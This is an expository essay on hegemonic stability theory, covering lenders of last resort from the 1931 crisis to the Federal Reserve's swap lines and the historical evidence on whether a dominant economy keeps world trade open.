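Conybeare was right that trade access is excludable, but this damages the theory less than it first appears to, because a hegemon that can exclude free riders has another way to make them contribute. However, Olson's argument then no longer explains why the hegemon has to contribute so much itself. Gowa thought the theory's more serious flaw was its neglect of politics among states that have no government above them. She was criticizing the collective-goods version, and her criticism fits well with Krasner's view that states worry about who gains more.

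### Benevolent and coercive hegemony

Snidal thought the theory appealed to people because, in what he called its benevolent strand, the hegemon's leadership makes every state better off. In the coercive strand, the hegemon makes other states share the cost and may keep most of the benefit.

In the earlier example, the fund costs 100, the leader gains 150, and ten small states gain 15 each. If the leader forces each small state to pay 5, they still net 10 each, and the leader's net gain rises from 50 to 100. This is coercion, but every state is better off than it would be without the fund. If the leader demands 20 from each, the small states lose 5 each and the leader nets 250. The leader uses force in both cases, so coercion alone doesn't show whether the weaker states gain from the order.

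The two strands also rest on different kinds of power. A benevolent hegemon pays because its own stake is large enough, so it may stop when that stake shrinks, while a coercive hegemon can continue for as long as it can collect from others. With 30 per cent of the benefit, it gains 90 and needs to collect only a little over 10 to make the fund worthwhile.

The British Empire is an example of a leader that collected payment for the protection it provided. After the First World War, India paid about 20 per cent of the British army's operating costs and between 10 and 20 per cent of the air force's, according to figures by the historian John Ferris cited in *The foreign policy of a declining power*. India had no independent government that could refuse. Partly because of this money, British commanders were inclined to see the defence of India as vital, which suggests that who pays for a service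 can affect whether a hegemon considers it necessary.

Whether such an arrangement was exploitation depends on what India would have paid and suffered without it, and nobody can observe that. The same problem applies to the view that the postwar American order was benevolent. A country's decision to stay shows that it preferred staying to leaving, given the penalties for leaving.

### Does the leader profit?

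Free trade costs a large country the gains it could have made from an optimal tariff, and economists have tried to estimate this loss for Britain. Gowa reports that Donald McCloskey put it at no more than 4 per cent of national income. Jagdish Bhagwati noted that this figure relied on intuition. Douglas Irwin instead estimated how strongly British trade responded to prices and arrived at a loss of about 0.5 per cent in the very short run. Over a longer period the loss became extremely small, since foreign buyers and sellers had more time to find alternatives.

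Irwin also considered whether Britain's example persuaded other countries to cut their tariffs. Once he counted the benefits of those cuts, Britain came out ahead. This last step is the most doubtful, because other governments may have had their own reasons for lowering tariffs. But even the highest estimate suggests the sacrifice was modest. Britain would not have needed to be especially generous to keep its market open, and other gains could have made up for the loss.

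Hegemons can also ask for favours in return. The United States encouraged the formation of the European Economic Community, even though this created a large trading bloc with a common tariff. Gowa suggests that early support allowed the United States to insist that the Community treat American companies investing there like European ones. Those companies could then build factories inside the bloc and avoid the tariff.

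Olson called gains like these selective incentives, meaning private benefits tied to a public good, which give someone a reason to supply it. They can change a leader's decision when its gain from the good is close to the cost. A leader that gains 90 from the rescue fund will not pay 100 for it, but it will if supplying the fund also brings it 15 in private business.

Issuing the international currency brings important gains of this kind. Besides the seigniorage that Gilpin describes, it can attract financial business. Eichengreen notes that in the late nineteenth century other governments envied London's trade in gold and commodities, and some hoped to win a share by copying Britain's gold standard. At Genoa in 1922, British officials wanted other countries to hold part of their reserves as deposits abroad, which would have helped London recover business it had lost to New York during the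 war. They also had other aims, including preventing worldwide deflation. Their proposals would have served both purposes, so it is hard to say how much Britain was offering to pay for order and how much it expected to earn from it.

These gains can turn into a liability. During the Second World War, Britain bought supplies from countries that used sterling and paid them in sterling, which they kept in London. This let Britain import during the war and settle later. By the time of the Bretton Woods negotiations, Britain did not have enough gold to cover these deposits, and the risk that holders could ask for gold threatened its plans to make sterling convertible again.

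## What happens in a financial crisis with and without a lender of last resort?

Banks and governments often have to repay their debts long before they collect the money owed to them. Usually this does no harm, because lenders renew their loans. In a panic lenders refuse, and a borrower can then fail for lack of cash even though it owns more than it owes. The absence of anyone to lend at such moments is a large part of Kindleberger's explanation of the Depression.

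### How a sound borrower can fail

A bank is solvent if its assets are worth more than its debts, and liquid if it can pay what people ask for today. Suppose a bank owes its depositors 100, keeps 20 in cash and has lent 90 to factories for five years. It is solvent, with 10 to spare. If depositors ask for 50, it must quickly sell loans to raise the other 30. If buyers pay only 60 per cent of what the loans are worth, it must sell loans worth 50 to get 30. That leaves it with loans of 40 and deposits of 50, so the run has made it insolvent.

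Even sensible depositors can cause a bank run. The last people in the queue get nothing, so anyone who sees a queue has a reason to join it, as Eichengreen (1996) explains in *Hegemonic Stability Theory and Economic Analysis*. The same can happen to a government. Eichengreen imagines a country, which he calls Mexico, with 20 billion dollars of debt in foreign currency and 8 billion in reserves. It can pay the interest indefinitely if investors keep their bonds, but if they all want their money back at once, it can repay only 40 per cent of the debt. The real Mexico had a crisis of this kind in 1994, though Eichengreen thought it also had underlying problems that called for a devaluation.

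Investors also learn from watching each other. An investor with private reasons to trust Mexico's finances may sell anyway if she sees 18 others sell and concludes that they know something she doesn't. The next investor learns nothing from her sale, but he has seen the same 18 sales, so he sells too. A fund manager may also follow the crowd because losing money along with everyone else hurts his reputation less than losing it alone.

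A panic can cross borders in the same way. When one country stops paying its debts, investors who know little about a neighbouring country may withdraw their money from it as a precaution. A panic can also spread because banks need cash. If a London bank cannot get its money out of Vienna, it may have to withdraw money from Berlin to pay its own depositors, even if it thinks the Berlin banks are sound.

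A lender of last resort could lend the bank in the first example 30 against some of its loans, so that it would not have to sell assets in a hurry. If depositors are confident that this will happen, most of them have no reason to withdraw, so a credible promise to lend may cost very little.

But if the bank's loans were worth only 60, it would have 80 in assets against debts of 100. Lending it cash would let the quickest depositors withdraw their money in full and leave the loss with the slower ones or with the lender. The lender often has only a few days to work out whether a bank is insolvent or just short of cash.

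### The crisis of 1931

In 1929 Austria's largest bank, the Creditanstalt, took over a failing competitor under government pressure. On 11 May 1931 it announced that it had lost 140 million schillings (about 20 million dollars), which was most of its capital. Depositors withdrew their money, and many exchanged their schillings for foreign currency, which drained the Austrian central bank's reserves.

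Austria turned for help to the Bank for International Settlements, which central banks had set up in Basel a year before. It took until the end of May to arrange a loan of 100 million schillings, about 14 million dollars, from a group of central banks, and Austria used it up within days. A second loan ran into political trouble because France wanted Austria to drop its plan for a customs union with Germany. In mid-June the Bank of England made a short-term advance on its own.

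By then the panic had reached Germany, whose banks had borrowed heavily abroad for short periods. On 20 June President Herbert Hoover proposed a one-year suspension of war debts and reparations, but France took more than two weeks to agree. Meanwhile, the Bank of England, the Bank of France, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York and the Bank for International Settlements each lent the German central bank 25 million dollars for about three weeks. The German central bank had used up this money by early July.

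The German central bank's president, Hans Luther, then asked for a much larger loan. French officials wanted political concessions, while the British and American central bankers wanted Germany to tighten credit at home first. On 13 July the Danatbank, one of the country's largest banks, did not open. The government closed the other banks for two days and soon restricted payments abroad. The four lenders renewed their existing loan but did not add to it.

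British banks now had money stuck in Germany, and foreigners began to withdraw theirs from London. Around the beginning of August, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York and the Bank of France lent Britain the equivalent of 250 million dollars. An official committee had just forecast a large budget deficit, and bankers in New York wanted a plan for closing it before they lent more. The Labour cabinet split over cutting unemployment benefit and resigned on 24 August. Four days later, the new government borrowed another 400 million dollars from banks in New York and Paris. Withdrawals sped up again in mid-September, after sailors protested against pay cuts, and on 21 September Britain stopped exchanging pounds for gold. About two dozen other countries devalued their currencies soon afterwards.

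### Unable and unwilling

Kindleberger blamed the Depression on Britain's inability and America's unwillingness to stabilize the world economy. Britain's inability was easy to see in 1931, when it lent to Austria in June and then borrowed from New York and Paris in August.

According to Mehrling (2023), in *Minsky and Kindleberger*, Kindleberger blamed the Depression on the lack of a leader only after rejecting two better-known explanations. Monetarists such as Milton Friedman and Anna Schwartz blamed the Federal Reserve, and Keynesians blamed a fall in spending. Kindleberger emphasised how falling prices spread from one market to another. In the last months of 1929, the stock market crash pulled down commodity prices, partly because shaken lenders in New York cut the credit that merchants used to buy commodities. Two years later, the fall of the pound pushed prices down in the United States,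 Germany and the countries still on gold. If the pound falls by a quarter, a British shirt that used to cost an American shop 4 dollars costs 3, and American shirtmakers have to cut their prices or lose the sale. Their debts stay the same, so some of them default, and their banks get into trouble. On this account, a lender that stopped one failure could prevent several others.

The best-known evidence of American unwillingness comes from two years after the crisis. *The London Monetary and Economic Conference of 1933* (Morrison 1993) describes how 66 nations met to revive trade and restore the gold standard. European governments also wanted relief from their war debts, but interest on these had made up almost 6 per cent of the US Treasury's receipts in 1931. By 15 June, American, British and French negotiators had tentatively agreed to limit swings in their currencies during the conference,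 though any government could withdraw in extraordinary circumstances. The news leaked, the dollar rose and American commodity prices fell. President Franklin Roosevelt, who was trying to raise prices at home, rejected the agreement two days later. In early July he also rejected a looser one, and the conference achieved nothing more.

Roosevelt refused to stabilise currencies, which is a different function from lending in a panic. American lenders supplied about half of the cash Britain needed in 1931, so their record in the crisis fits Kindleberger's description less well than Roosevelt's does.

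### What Eichengreen found

Eichengreen doubts that more American lending would have changed much in 1931. Britain raised $650 million with little delay. Countries under pressure borrowed about $1 billion in all, roughly a tenth of the world's short-term international debt. Relative to world imports, this was more than the International Monetary Fund had available in the mid-1970s. A coalition of creditors provided the money, so the lack of a single dominant lender did not prevent large-scale lending.

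Whether a still larger loan would have saved the pound depends on why people were selling it. If they had only temporarily lost confidence, a large enough loan could have worked. If they were reacting to a budget deficit that weakened Britain's balance of payments, a loan would just have delayed the devaluation. Historians disagree about how much the deficit mattered. Eichengreen thinks that even if the loss of confidence was temporary, the loan would have had to be extremely large by the standards of either British or American hegemony.

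His evidence from before 1914 is more damaging to the idea that order needs a single lender. Kindleberger himself observed that in the crises of 1873, 1890 and 1907 the Bank of England would have been a "borrower of last resort". In 1890 Baring Brothers, a leading London bank, nearly failed because of its investments in Argentina, and the Bank of England borrowed 3 million pounds in gold from the Bank of France. If the hegemon was the country that rescued the system, France could be called the hegemon, which would undermine the view that the gold standard lasted because London managed it.

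London had borrowed from Paris before. *Financial Instability and International-Lender-of-Last-Resort Theory* (Carré and Le Maux, 2022) describes a three-month loan of 2 million pounds in 1839, which some in Britain considered almost a national humiliation. Until 1844 the Bank of England and the Bank of France also cooperated informally. Each tried to keep its lending rate at 4 per cent, so a small rise in one city did not provoke a large one in the other. An Act of that year led the Bank of England to follow market rates instead, and its rate began to swing between 2 and 10 per cent. In the crisis of 1857, the Bank of France responded by raising its rate to 8 per cent, which increased the alarm in London further. Central banks before 1914 sometimes cooperated and sometimes made each other's problems worse.

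Kindleberger's reading better explains why help came so slowly to Austria and Germany. Each creditor had its own conditions, and France could hold up a rescue because of an unrelated dispute over a customs union. A lender rich enough to act alone would not have needed French consent. His reading also helps explain the contest for gold in the preceding years, when central banks kept raising interest rates to draw gold from each other. Between 1928 and 1932, the French share of the world's gold reserves rose from 13 to 28 per cent. By the end of 1932, France and the United States together held nearly 63 per cent, which left other countries short of gold. Before the war, the Bank of England had been strong enough to set its rate with other central banks' reactions in mind. Eichengreen considers the interwar contest for gold the best evidence that a hegemon matters.

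His own reading better explains how the gold standard survived earlier crises even though its leading central bank had to borrow, and why Britain abandoned gold after receiving more help than anyone else. Neither reading shows whether a quick and generous loan to Austria in May would have stopped the panic at its source. Such a loan would have cost the United States very little compared with what it lent Britain three months later. But the Creditanstalt was short of capital as well as cash, and its losses turned out to be several times larger than it had announced. Because a lender of last resort expects to be repaid, someone else would have had to absorb those losses.

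### The dollar swap lines

Banks outside the United States had borrowed huge sums in dollars, and in 2008 the lenders stopped renewing the loans. The Federal Reserve, the American central bank, got dollars to these banks through currency swaps with other central banks.

Suppose the European Central Bank wants 12 billion dollars when a euro is worth 1.20 dollars. It gives the Federal Reserve 10 billion euros and receives 12 billion dollars, which it can lend to a bank in Frankfurt. Three months later, the two central banks return the same amounts, and the European Central Bank pays interest. As the Council on Foreign Relations' *Central Bank Currency Swaps Tracker* explains, the central bank that receives the money lends it on at its own risk. If the Frankfurt bank fails, the European Central Bank still owes the Federal Reserve 12 billion dollars.

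The Federal Reserve had used swap lines since the 1960s. Under Bretton Woods, according to Carré and Le Maux, the lines served mainly to defend fixed exchange rates, were limited in size, and let either side draw on them. The 2007–09 lines supplied dollars in one direction, to keep private banks from failing, and from October 2008 the largest lines had no upper limit.

The unlimited lines went to the central banks of Britain, Japan, Switzerland and the euro area. Canada's line stayed capped at 30 billion dollars, and its central bank did not draw on it during the crisis. All five now have standing lines. Al Majalla's *Will Trump use the Federal Reserve as leverage, too?* lists nine others that received temporary lines: Norway, Sweden, Denmark, Australia, New Zealand, Mexico, Brazil, South Korea and Singapore. CFO India (2025) puts the amounts at 583 billion dollars in the 2008 crisis and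 450 billion during the Covid pandemic in 2020. The emergency loans of 1931 totaled about 1 billion, though prices were much lower and the world economy much smaller then.

The Federal Reserve turned down requests for swap lines from Iceland, whose three largest banks collapsed in October 2008, and from Indonesia. Mint's *Exorbitant privilege* says that the Fed applied strict criteria to emerging economies and encouraged those that did not meet them to look elsewhere.

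In 2020 the Federal Reserve offered countries without a swap line a more limited facility, FIMA, which lends dollars to foreign central banks against the US government bonds they own. This also helped the United States. According to Brookings, foreign investors sold about $150 billion of these bonds in March 2020 and another $70 billion in April, which put pressure on the American bond market. A central bank that could borrow against its bonds had less need to sell them. But a country with few American bonds could borrow little through the facility, however sound its banks were.

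### Doubts about the lines in 2025 and 2026

In March 2025, after disputes between the United States and Europe over NATO, Ukraine and trade, European officials began to ask whether they could still count on the swap lines. Euro-area banks get about 17 per cent of their funding in dollars. Six people familiar with the discussions told Reuters that they thought a refusal highly unlikely, but that officials were informally discussing alternatives (*Europe questions Fed's dollar support*, 2025). Four of the six said some officials thought the Trump administration might gradually press the Federal Reserve into withholding dollars, according to Fidelity's fuller version of the story, *Some European officials weigh if they can rely on Fed for dollars*. A think tank's report to the European Parliament considered the same possibility that month, according to Asia Times.

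Later that year the US administration gave Argentina a $20 billion credit line through the Treasury, not the Federal Reserve, shortly before an election there. Argentina had a history of default, but its president was a political ally of Donald Trump.

In 2026 Kevin Warsh, Trump's choice to lead the Federal Reserve, told senators that the Fed's independence in setting interest rates did not fully extend to its other operations, including those in international finance. Zawya's *World awaits new Fed Chair's vision on independence* reports that this unsettled central bankers abroad, though most expected no big change because the Fed's currency swap lines protect the American economy too. The five standing lines come up for renewal each year. *Πρόταση της Fed για την επέκταση της γραμμής ανταλλαγής νομισμάτων* (2026), from the Greek news site in.gr, reports that several members of the Fed's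 policy committee suggested renewing them for longer to support financial stability.

The United Arab Emirates asked for a line without claiming to need a rescue. "It is an elite matter. It is not about bailing out," its trade minister said, as quoted by Fortune (2026). Researchers at the Peterson Institute, an economics think tank in Washington, warned that the Federal Reserve would go well outside its accepted role if it gave a line to a favoured ally that was not short of dollars.

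The FIMA facility has also drawn political requests. On 31 July 2026 the US Treasury joined Japan in buying yen to support the currency. Two days later, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called for raising the facility's limit, which is 60 billion dollars in loans to each central bank, and Japan said it planned to use the facility to fund further purchases. *The FIMA Cap and the Fed's Balance Sheet* (Money, Banking and Financial Markets, 2026) objected that a higher limit would give a foreign government short-term control over the size of the Federal Reserve's balance sheet. In October, the chairman of the House of Representatives' committee on China asked for a review of Hong Kong's access. *美共和党议员促美联储审查香港使用美元流动性工具资格* (Lianhe Zaobao) reports that his reasons included Hong Kong's treatment of democracy activists, which does not affect its ability to repay a loan.

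None of this means that Canada, Britain, Japan, Switzerland or the euro area has been refused. *The Federal Reserve as the World's Unofficial Central Bank* (Wang, 2026) still described their lines as standing arrangements in October 2026. But a panic depends on what people expect, so doubts about the lines can do damage before anyone tries to draw on one and is refused.

Other countries have built their own swap networks. In September 2026 the United Arab Emirates renewed a 1.36 billion dollar currency swap with Egypt, and The National's *UAE and Egypt renew Dh5bn currency swap deal to enhance economic development* (2026) mentions others with China, Turkey and Bahrain. These swaps provide dirhams, yuan or lira, which are useful for trade between the partners but do not repay dollar debts.

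### Why the lender keeps its discretion

In each of these episodes, the lender decided whom to help and on what terms. No court could have ordered France to rescue Austria in 1931 or the Federal Reserve to rescue Iceland in 2008. This discretion comes partly from international anarchy, but national central banks also have a good deal of it. Even a lender that promised to help every solvent bank would have to judge which banks were solvent, and in a panic the price of a bank's assets depends partly on whether it gets the loan.

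A lender of last resort is less effective when it can choose whether to lend. If depositors think there is a one-in-three chance that it will refuse, they still have a reason to withdraw their money. The lender may then need to provide far more cash than if it had made a firm promise. Mehrling reports that Kindleberger considered last-resort lending much less reliable between countries than within one, and thought this was why the crises that grow large are so often international. National central banks can stop many domestic crises early.

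A firm promise of rescue also creates what economists call moral hazard, which means that people take more risk when they expect someone else to bear part of the loss. Suppose a bank can borrow dollars for five years at a cost of 4 million a year, or for three months at a time at a cost of 3 million a year. Short-term borrowing saves 1 million a year, but it carries a one-in-twenty chance each year of a panic that would cost the bank 40 million. The expected loss is 2 million a year, which is more than the saving, so the bank borrows for five years. If the bank expects to be rescued in three panics out of four, its expected loss falls to half a million a year, and it chooses the three-month loans. When many banks make the same choice, the next panic becomes more likely and larger.

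Some economists go further and blame most crises on the expectation of rescue. Eichengreen accepts moral hazard as an argument against intervention, but not the claim that efficient markets would never panic without a good reason. The panic of 1931 supports him on this point, since it spread through several countries where nobody could have counted on a rescue. The euro-area banks' dependence on dollars is harder to interpret. The swap lines may have encouraged it, but these banks also have customers who trade and borrow in dollars.

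### From lending to supervision

A lender that wants to rescue banks without encouraging recklessness ends up supervising them. It has to limit the risks they take before a crisis, and it has to know their condition in advance because it won't have time to find out once the crisis starts.

The Federal Reserve went through this in 2008. In March it began lending to Wall Street investment banks, which it did not supervise, and soon placed staff inside them to check their finances. In September the two largest survivors, Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley, became bank holding companies, a legal status that put them under the Fed's permanent supervision. The banks wanted the safety of its support, and the Fed wanted to know the condition of the firms it was supporting. Carré and Le Maux find a similar expansion over a longer period, with central banks lending against more kinds of assets and to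 more kinds of borrowers as finance has developed new securities and new institutions to hold them.

Bank supervision has also spread across borders. In 1974 the failure of a German bank, Herstatt, left banks in other countries without dollars they were owed. The central banks of the leading economies responded by setting up a committee in Basel to coordinate supervision, and in 1988 it agreed on minimum capital requirements for international banks. No dominant state had to impose this cooperation, although the United States and Britain pressed the others to accept the capital rules.

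Lending to governments involves a different kind of oversight. New York bankers wanted to see Britain's budget in 1931. When the United States lent to Mexico in 1995, it required Mexico's oil export proceeds to pass through an account at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, which could keep the money if Mexico did not repay. Such conditions protect the lender, but they also give it a say in decisions that voters expect their own government to make.

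Swap lines reduce the Federal Reserve's need to inspect banks in Frankfurt or Tokyo, because the foreign central bank bears the risk of lending to them. The Federal Reserve relies on that central bank to repay and to judge its own banks well. This is one reason to offer standing lines to only a few central banks. Under that policy, countries with weaker institutions, which may need the dollars most, have to look for help elsewhere.

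## Does open trade depend on a dominant market?

A country that cannot borrow dollars in a crisis may still earn them by selling goods abroad. In the early 1980s, many developing countries could not repay their dollar debts on time. Webb and Krasner credit the United States with acting as a "market of last resort" because it kept buying foreign goods while lending to the largest debtors. But the American market was not completely open. According to figures they quote, quotas and other non-tariff restrictions covered 6 per cent of American manufactured imports in 1980 and 13 per cent in 1983.

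### How one market could keep others open

A large open market gives other countries a reason to keep their own markets open. Suppose a tariff on foreign steel would earn a small country's steelmakers an extra 5 million a year. The country's farmers make 8 million a year by selling to a large country, which would retaliate by shutting them out. The farmers would lose more than the steelmakers would gain, so the government has a reason to refuse the tariff. If the large country has already closed its market, the farmers have no sales there to lose, and the steelmakers will probably get the tariff.

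Trade barriers can also spread when exporters divert unsold goods to other markets. If one country stops buying Argentine beef, exporters offer it more cheaply elsewhere, and farmers there demand protection too. A very large market can absorb the surplus before this happens. Several medium-sized countries could absorb it together, but each government would worry about being the last one open and receiving everything the others had turned away.

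Both arguments depend on how the large country uses its market. It has to keep buying in a slump, and it has to be willing to shut out countries that close their own markets, or the threat of retaliation won't work. If it stays open whatever others do, it provides a market for their surplus but gives them no reason to stay open themselves.

### Krasner's test

In 1976 Krasner compared the power of the leading economy with the openness of world trade over about 150 years. He measured power by comparing the leader with its nearest rival on income per person, size of the economy, and shares of world trade and foreign investment. He measured openness by tariff levels, trade as a share of national income, and how much trade stayed within regional blocs, such as the one between France and its West African colonies.

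He used three measures of openness because each can mislead by itself. A low tariff can keep out foreign goods if domestic producers have almost the same costs, and governments can replace tariffs with quotas. Trade can also grow for reasons unrelated to trade policy.

Stephen Krasner's theory predicts that trade will open while a hegemon is rising and close as it declines. By his own account, three of the six periods he examined fit this prediction.

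| Period | Leading economy | World trade | Fits the theory? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1820–1879 | Britain, rising | Opened | Yes |
| 1880–1900 | Britain, starting to decline | Closed somewhat | Yes |
| 1900–1913 | Britain, declining further | Opened, though tariffs hardly changed | Not fully |
| 1919–1939 | United States | Closed sharply | Not fully |
| 1945–1960 | United States, far ahead | Opened | Yes |
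| 1960 to the mid-1970s | United States, declining | Opened further | Not fully |

Even the periods that fit the theory do not fit it completely. After the Second World War, tariffs fell and trade grew, but all four of the regional ties that Krasner examined were stronger in 1954 than in 1938 and began to weaken only later in the 1950s. In the nineteenth century, the United States kept its tariffs high while much of Europe lowered them. Krasner's explanation is that Britain was not strong enough to persuade or force the United States to change its policy.

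The interwar period is hard to classify. The United States had by far the largest economy, but in the late 1920s its share of world trade was only 26 per cent greater than its nearest rival's. In the late nineteenth century, Britain's share had been about twice its nearest rival's. The closure of trade in the 1930s supports the theory if the United States was not yet dominant enough in trade to count as a hegemon, and counts against it otherwise.

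Krasner noticed that policy changed in the direction he expected, but late. Britain stayed committed to free trade long after its lead had begun to shrink, and the United States did not promote open trade until well after it had become the strongest economy. He attributed these delays to governments rarely making large changes without a shock, such as the Irish famine of the 1840s or a world war, and to a policy strengthening the groups that benefit from it while it lasts. Free trade enriched British exporters and bankers and weakened the farmers who might have opposed it. In the United States, a century of protection built up industries that depended on tariffs.

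This explanation is plausible, but it makes the theory much harder to test, because if trade stays open after a hegemon declines, one can say that closure is still to come. Krasner did not specify how long the delay should last, and in 1989 he and Webb acknowledged that nobody had yet studied the delays systematically.

### Did Britain open other countries' markets?

Britain's Corn Laws restricted grain imports, which kept bread expensive and benefited landowners. Parliament repealed them in 1846, after industrialists had campaigned for repeal. Farmers adapted well enough that agricultural incomes did not fall for about thirty years. Foreign grain growers gained a large market, whether or not their own governments admitted British goods.

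Few European governments immediately followed Britain in cutting tariffs. Lacher and Germann argue in *Before Hegemony* that Britain was neither able nor willing to negotiate or enforce matching cuts. It also did nothing to stop trading partners from returning to protection later. By opening its market unconditionally, Britain had given up the threat of restricting access for countries that kept their own tariffs high.

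In 1860 Britain and France signed the Cobden-Chevalier Treaty. France lifted its bans on many manufactured imports and cut tariffs, while Britain reduced duties on goods including French wine. Other European countries then signed a series of treaties with each other. Many contained a most-favoured-nation clause, which passed each tariff cut on to other partners.

Krasner thinks British power helped produce the treaty, because the French emperor, Louis Napoleon, cared more about good relations with Britain than about trade. Lacher and Germann point out that France did the most to build the treaty network, which the British government had not wanted. Both accounts could be true if France signed the first treaty to keep Britain's friendship and then built the rest of the network for its own reasons.

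McKeown (1983), in *Hegemonic stability theory and 19th century tariff levels in Europe*, found that Britain generally did not behave as the theory implies a hegemon should. One of the histories he used contained only one clear case of Britain linking tariffs to another issue. In 1836 Britain warned Portugal that higher tariffs might make it "extremely indifferent" to Portuguese security, and Portugal raised its tariffs anyway. McKeown instead explained changes in tariffs by a "political business cycle", in which economic conditions at home affect the political demand for protection.

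His conclusion concerns Europe, and Britain treated weaker countries very differently. After losing a war to Britain, China accepted low tariffs in the 1842 Treaty of Nanking. Britain also set trade policy for most of its colonies. The theory's coercive version therefore describes British policy in parts of Asia much better than British policy in Europe, where Britain faced states it could not easily coerce.

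Britain's example might still have influenced other countries without any pressure. Tena-Junguito, Lampe and Tâmega, in *How much trade liberalization was there in the world*, studied tariffs on 11 kinds of manufactured goods in 41 countries and colonies between 1846 and 1880. Many governments charged a fixed sum per ton or per yard, so the study used British export prices to convert these sums into percentages. For example, a duty of 1 pound per ton on iron worth 5 pounds a ton became 20 per cent.

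In one study's data, average tariffs on manufactures were already falling in the 1850s, even with Britain excluded, though they fell little in north-western Europe. The treaties of the 1860s continued the trend within Europe, while countries outside the treaty network did not, on average, cut their tariffs further. Britain therefore looks typical of its time, which weakens the case for British leadership. But the study leaves out farm goods, and grain was the main subject of Britain's 1846 reform. It also cannot show how many of the other countries were copying Britain.

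Even Britain's reputation as a free trader depends on how one measures openness. According to Nye's *Political Economy of Anglo-French Trade, 1689-1899*, average British tariffs stayed higher than French ones until the last few decades of the nineteenth century. Britain let in most manufactures and raw materials freely but heavily taxed wine, spirits, tea, sugar and tobacco, mostly for revenue. If a country imports £90 million worth of cotton and grain duty-free and charges 100 per cent on £10 million worth of wine and tea, its average tariff is 10 per cent. That average doesn't show that foreign cotton growers can sell there freely while winemakers face a duty equal to the price of their wine.

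Britain did better at taking in surplus goods. When railways brought cheap grain from the American Midwest to Europe in the late 1870s, Germany, France, Italy and Russia raised their tariffs. Britain let the grain in and allowed its own farming to shrink. This was close to what Kindleberger wanted from a leader, but it did not keep the other large European markets open. Trade as a share of income fell only modestly, and Britain's open market may have helped to limit the damage.

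### From the tariff of 1930 to negotiated cuts

The Smoot-Hawley Tariff Act of 1930 added to tariffs the United States had already raised in 1922. Krasner puts much of the blame on the way Congress made trade policy. Its committees heard from almost every industry, and when industries disagreed, the committees tended to raise protection for everyone. A shoemaker might oppose a tariff on leather but accept it in return for a higher tariff on shoes. The cost fell on customers and exporters, who had less influence over the bill.

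The act's separate effect on the wave of protection abroad is hard to measure because other pressures were growing at the same time. European governments protected their farmers throughout the 1920s, and Britain raised tariffs in 1931, the year it left the gold standard. Some of these governments might have closed their markets even if the United States had not. But the American tariff took away a large market just as European exporters were losing sales elsewhere, and it weakened the argument that countries would be rewarded for keeping their own markets open.

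In 1934 the Reciprocal Trade Agreements Act let the president negotiate tariff cuts with foreign governments. American exporters now had a reason to support a cut on Swedish goods, for example, because Sweden could cut its tariffs on American goods in return. By 1945 agreements with 27 countries had cut American duties by an average of 44 per cent on 64 per cent of dutiable items. The effect was limited, however, because American tariffs had been so high. A duty of 50 per cent, cut by 44 per cent, would still have been 28 per cent.

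American power had not suddenly grown between 1930 and 1934. The economy was in a depression, and the main change was in who set tariffs and how. This suggests that, to keep trade open, a dominant market needs a government that can resist demands for protection, or at least set exporters' interests against them.

The United States had much more influence when 23 countries met in Geneva in 1947 for the first round of tariff cuts under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade. It used its economic leverage over Britain to press for an end to imperial preference, the lower tariffs that Britain and its empire charged each other. But it accepted Japanese import restrictions and, later, the European Common Market to keep Japan and Western Europe on its side in the Cold War.

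Trade negotiations continued after the American lead had narrowed. According to Webb and Krasner, the Tokyo Round of the late 1970s finished removing tariffs as a serious barrier to trade among rich countries. World trade grew 1.4 times as fast as world output in the 1970s, almost the same ratio as in the 1960s. Quotas and other restrictions became more important, but there are no comparable figures from the 1950s and 1960s to show whether total protection rose.

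### What the statistical tests found

Edward Mansfield's *The Concentration of Capabilities and International Trade* (1992) used regression analysis, which estimates how one quantity changes with another while holding others constant. He measured trade by the value of world exports relative to world production, in data running from the middle of the nineteenth century to the 1960s. For power, he used an index of how unequally the major powers share population, industry and military resources. If N powers hold shares s₁ to s_N, the index is

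C = √[(s₁² + s₂² + … + s_N² − 1/N) / (1 − 1/N)].

The concentration index is 0 when all the powers have equal shares and 1 when one has everything. Four powers with shares of 40, 20, 20 and 20 per cent score 0.2. If the leader has 70 per cent and the other three have 10 per cent each, the score is 0.6.

Mansfield found a U-shaped relationship between the concentration of power and world trade relative to output. Trade was highest when power was either very concentrated or spread quite evenly, and lowest in between. One explanation, based on the optimal tariff, is that no country is large enough to gain much by taxing imports when power is spread evenly, but several can when there are a few large powers. A single dominant country could gain the most from such taxes, but it may gain more by keeping the whole system open.

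This supports the claim that a hegemon can favour open trade, but not the claim that open trade requires one. It also resembles Krasner's original argument that trade could be open among many small, developed states but would be closed among a few large, unequally developed ones. The popular version of the theory includes only his prediction about the hegemon.

Gowa and Mansfield (1993), in *Power Politics and International Trade*, studied trade between pairs of major powers over eighty years from 1905. They found that allies traded more with each other, especially when two rival blocs dominated world politics. This fits the security version of the theory, since a country has less reason to fear an ally's gains from trade. Some of the trade growth after 1945 may therefore have come from the Cold War alliances rather than from American economic dominance itself.

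Governments have other reasons to set tariffs. The economic historian Williamson studied tariffs over 150 years and found that the need for revenue and the wish to respond to other countries' tariffs influenced policy throughout. A poor country without an income tax may keep its tariffs high because officials can collect money more easily at a port than from thousands of farms.

Collecting more data cannot make up for the small number of hegemons. A study may cover dozens of years, but most of its observations come from two cases, Britain and the United States. In both cases, much else was changing along with the hegemon's power, including transport costs, alliances and economic ideas. Lacher and Germann argue that Britain did not act as a hegemon in Europe. If they are right, there is only one case, and no statistical method can separate the effects of American dominance from everything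 else that was distinctive about the decades after 1945.

### The American tariffs of 2025 and 2026

In April 2025 the United States moved sharply away from the policy it had begun in 1934. Its average tariff on imports had been about 2.5 per cent. Krugman, in *The Trump Tariffs, Round IV*, calculates that the tariffs President Trump announced that month would have raised it to about 20 per cent, roughly the level under Smoot-Hawley. The administration later changed the rates many times. Yale University's Budget Lab estimated the average at 17.9 per cent at the end of October 2025, the highest since 1934, according to Distribution Strategy's *Effective U.S. tariff rate hits 17.9% and What It Means for Distributors*.

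Trump had imposed many of the tariffs under a law that gives the president economic powers in an emergency. On 20 February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled six to three that this law did not authorise tariffs. The government had to refund much of the money. Caixin's *301过剩产能关税落地后，美国整体关税税率如何？* (2026) says that refunds came to nearly half of tariff revenue for the 2026 fiscal year.

Four days after the ruling, the administration introduced a general surcharge of 10 per cent under a different law, which limited it to 150 days. When the surcharge expired in July, the administration imposed duties of mostly 10 or 12.5 per cent on imports from about 60 economies, which it accused of failing to keep out goods made with forced labour.

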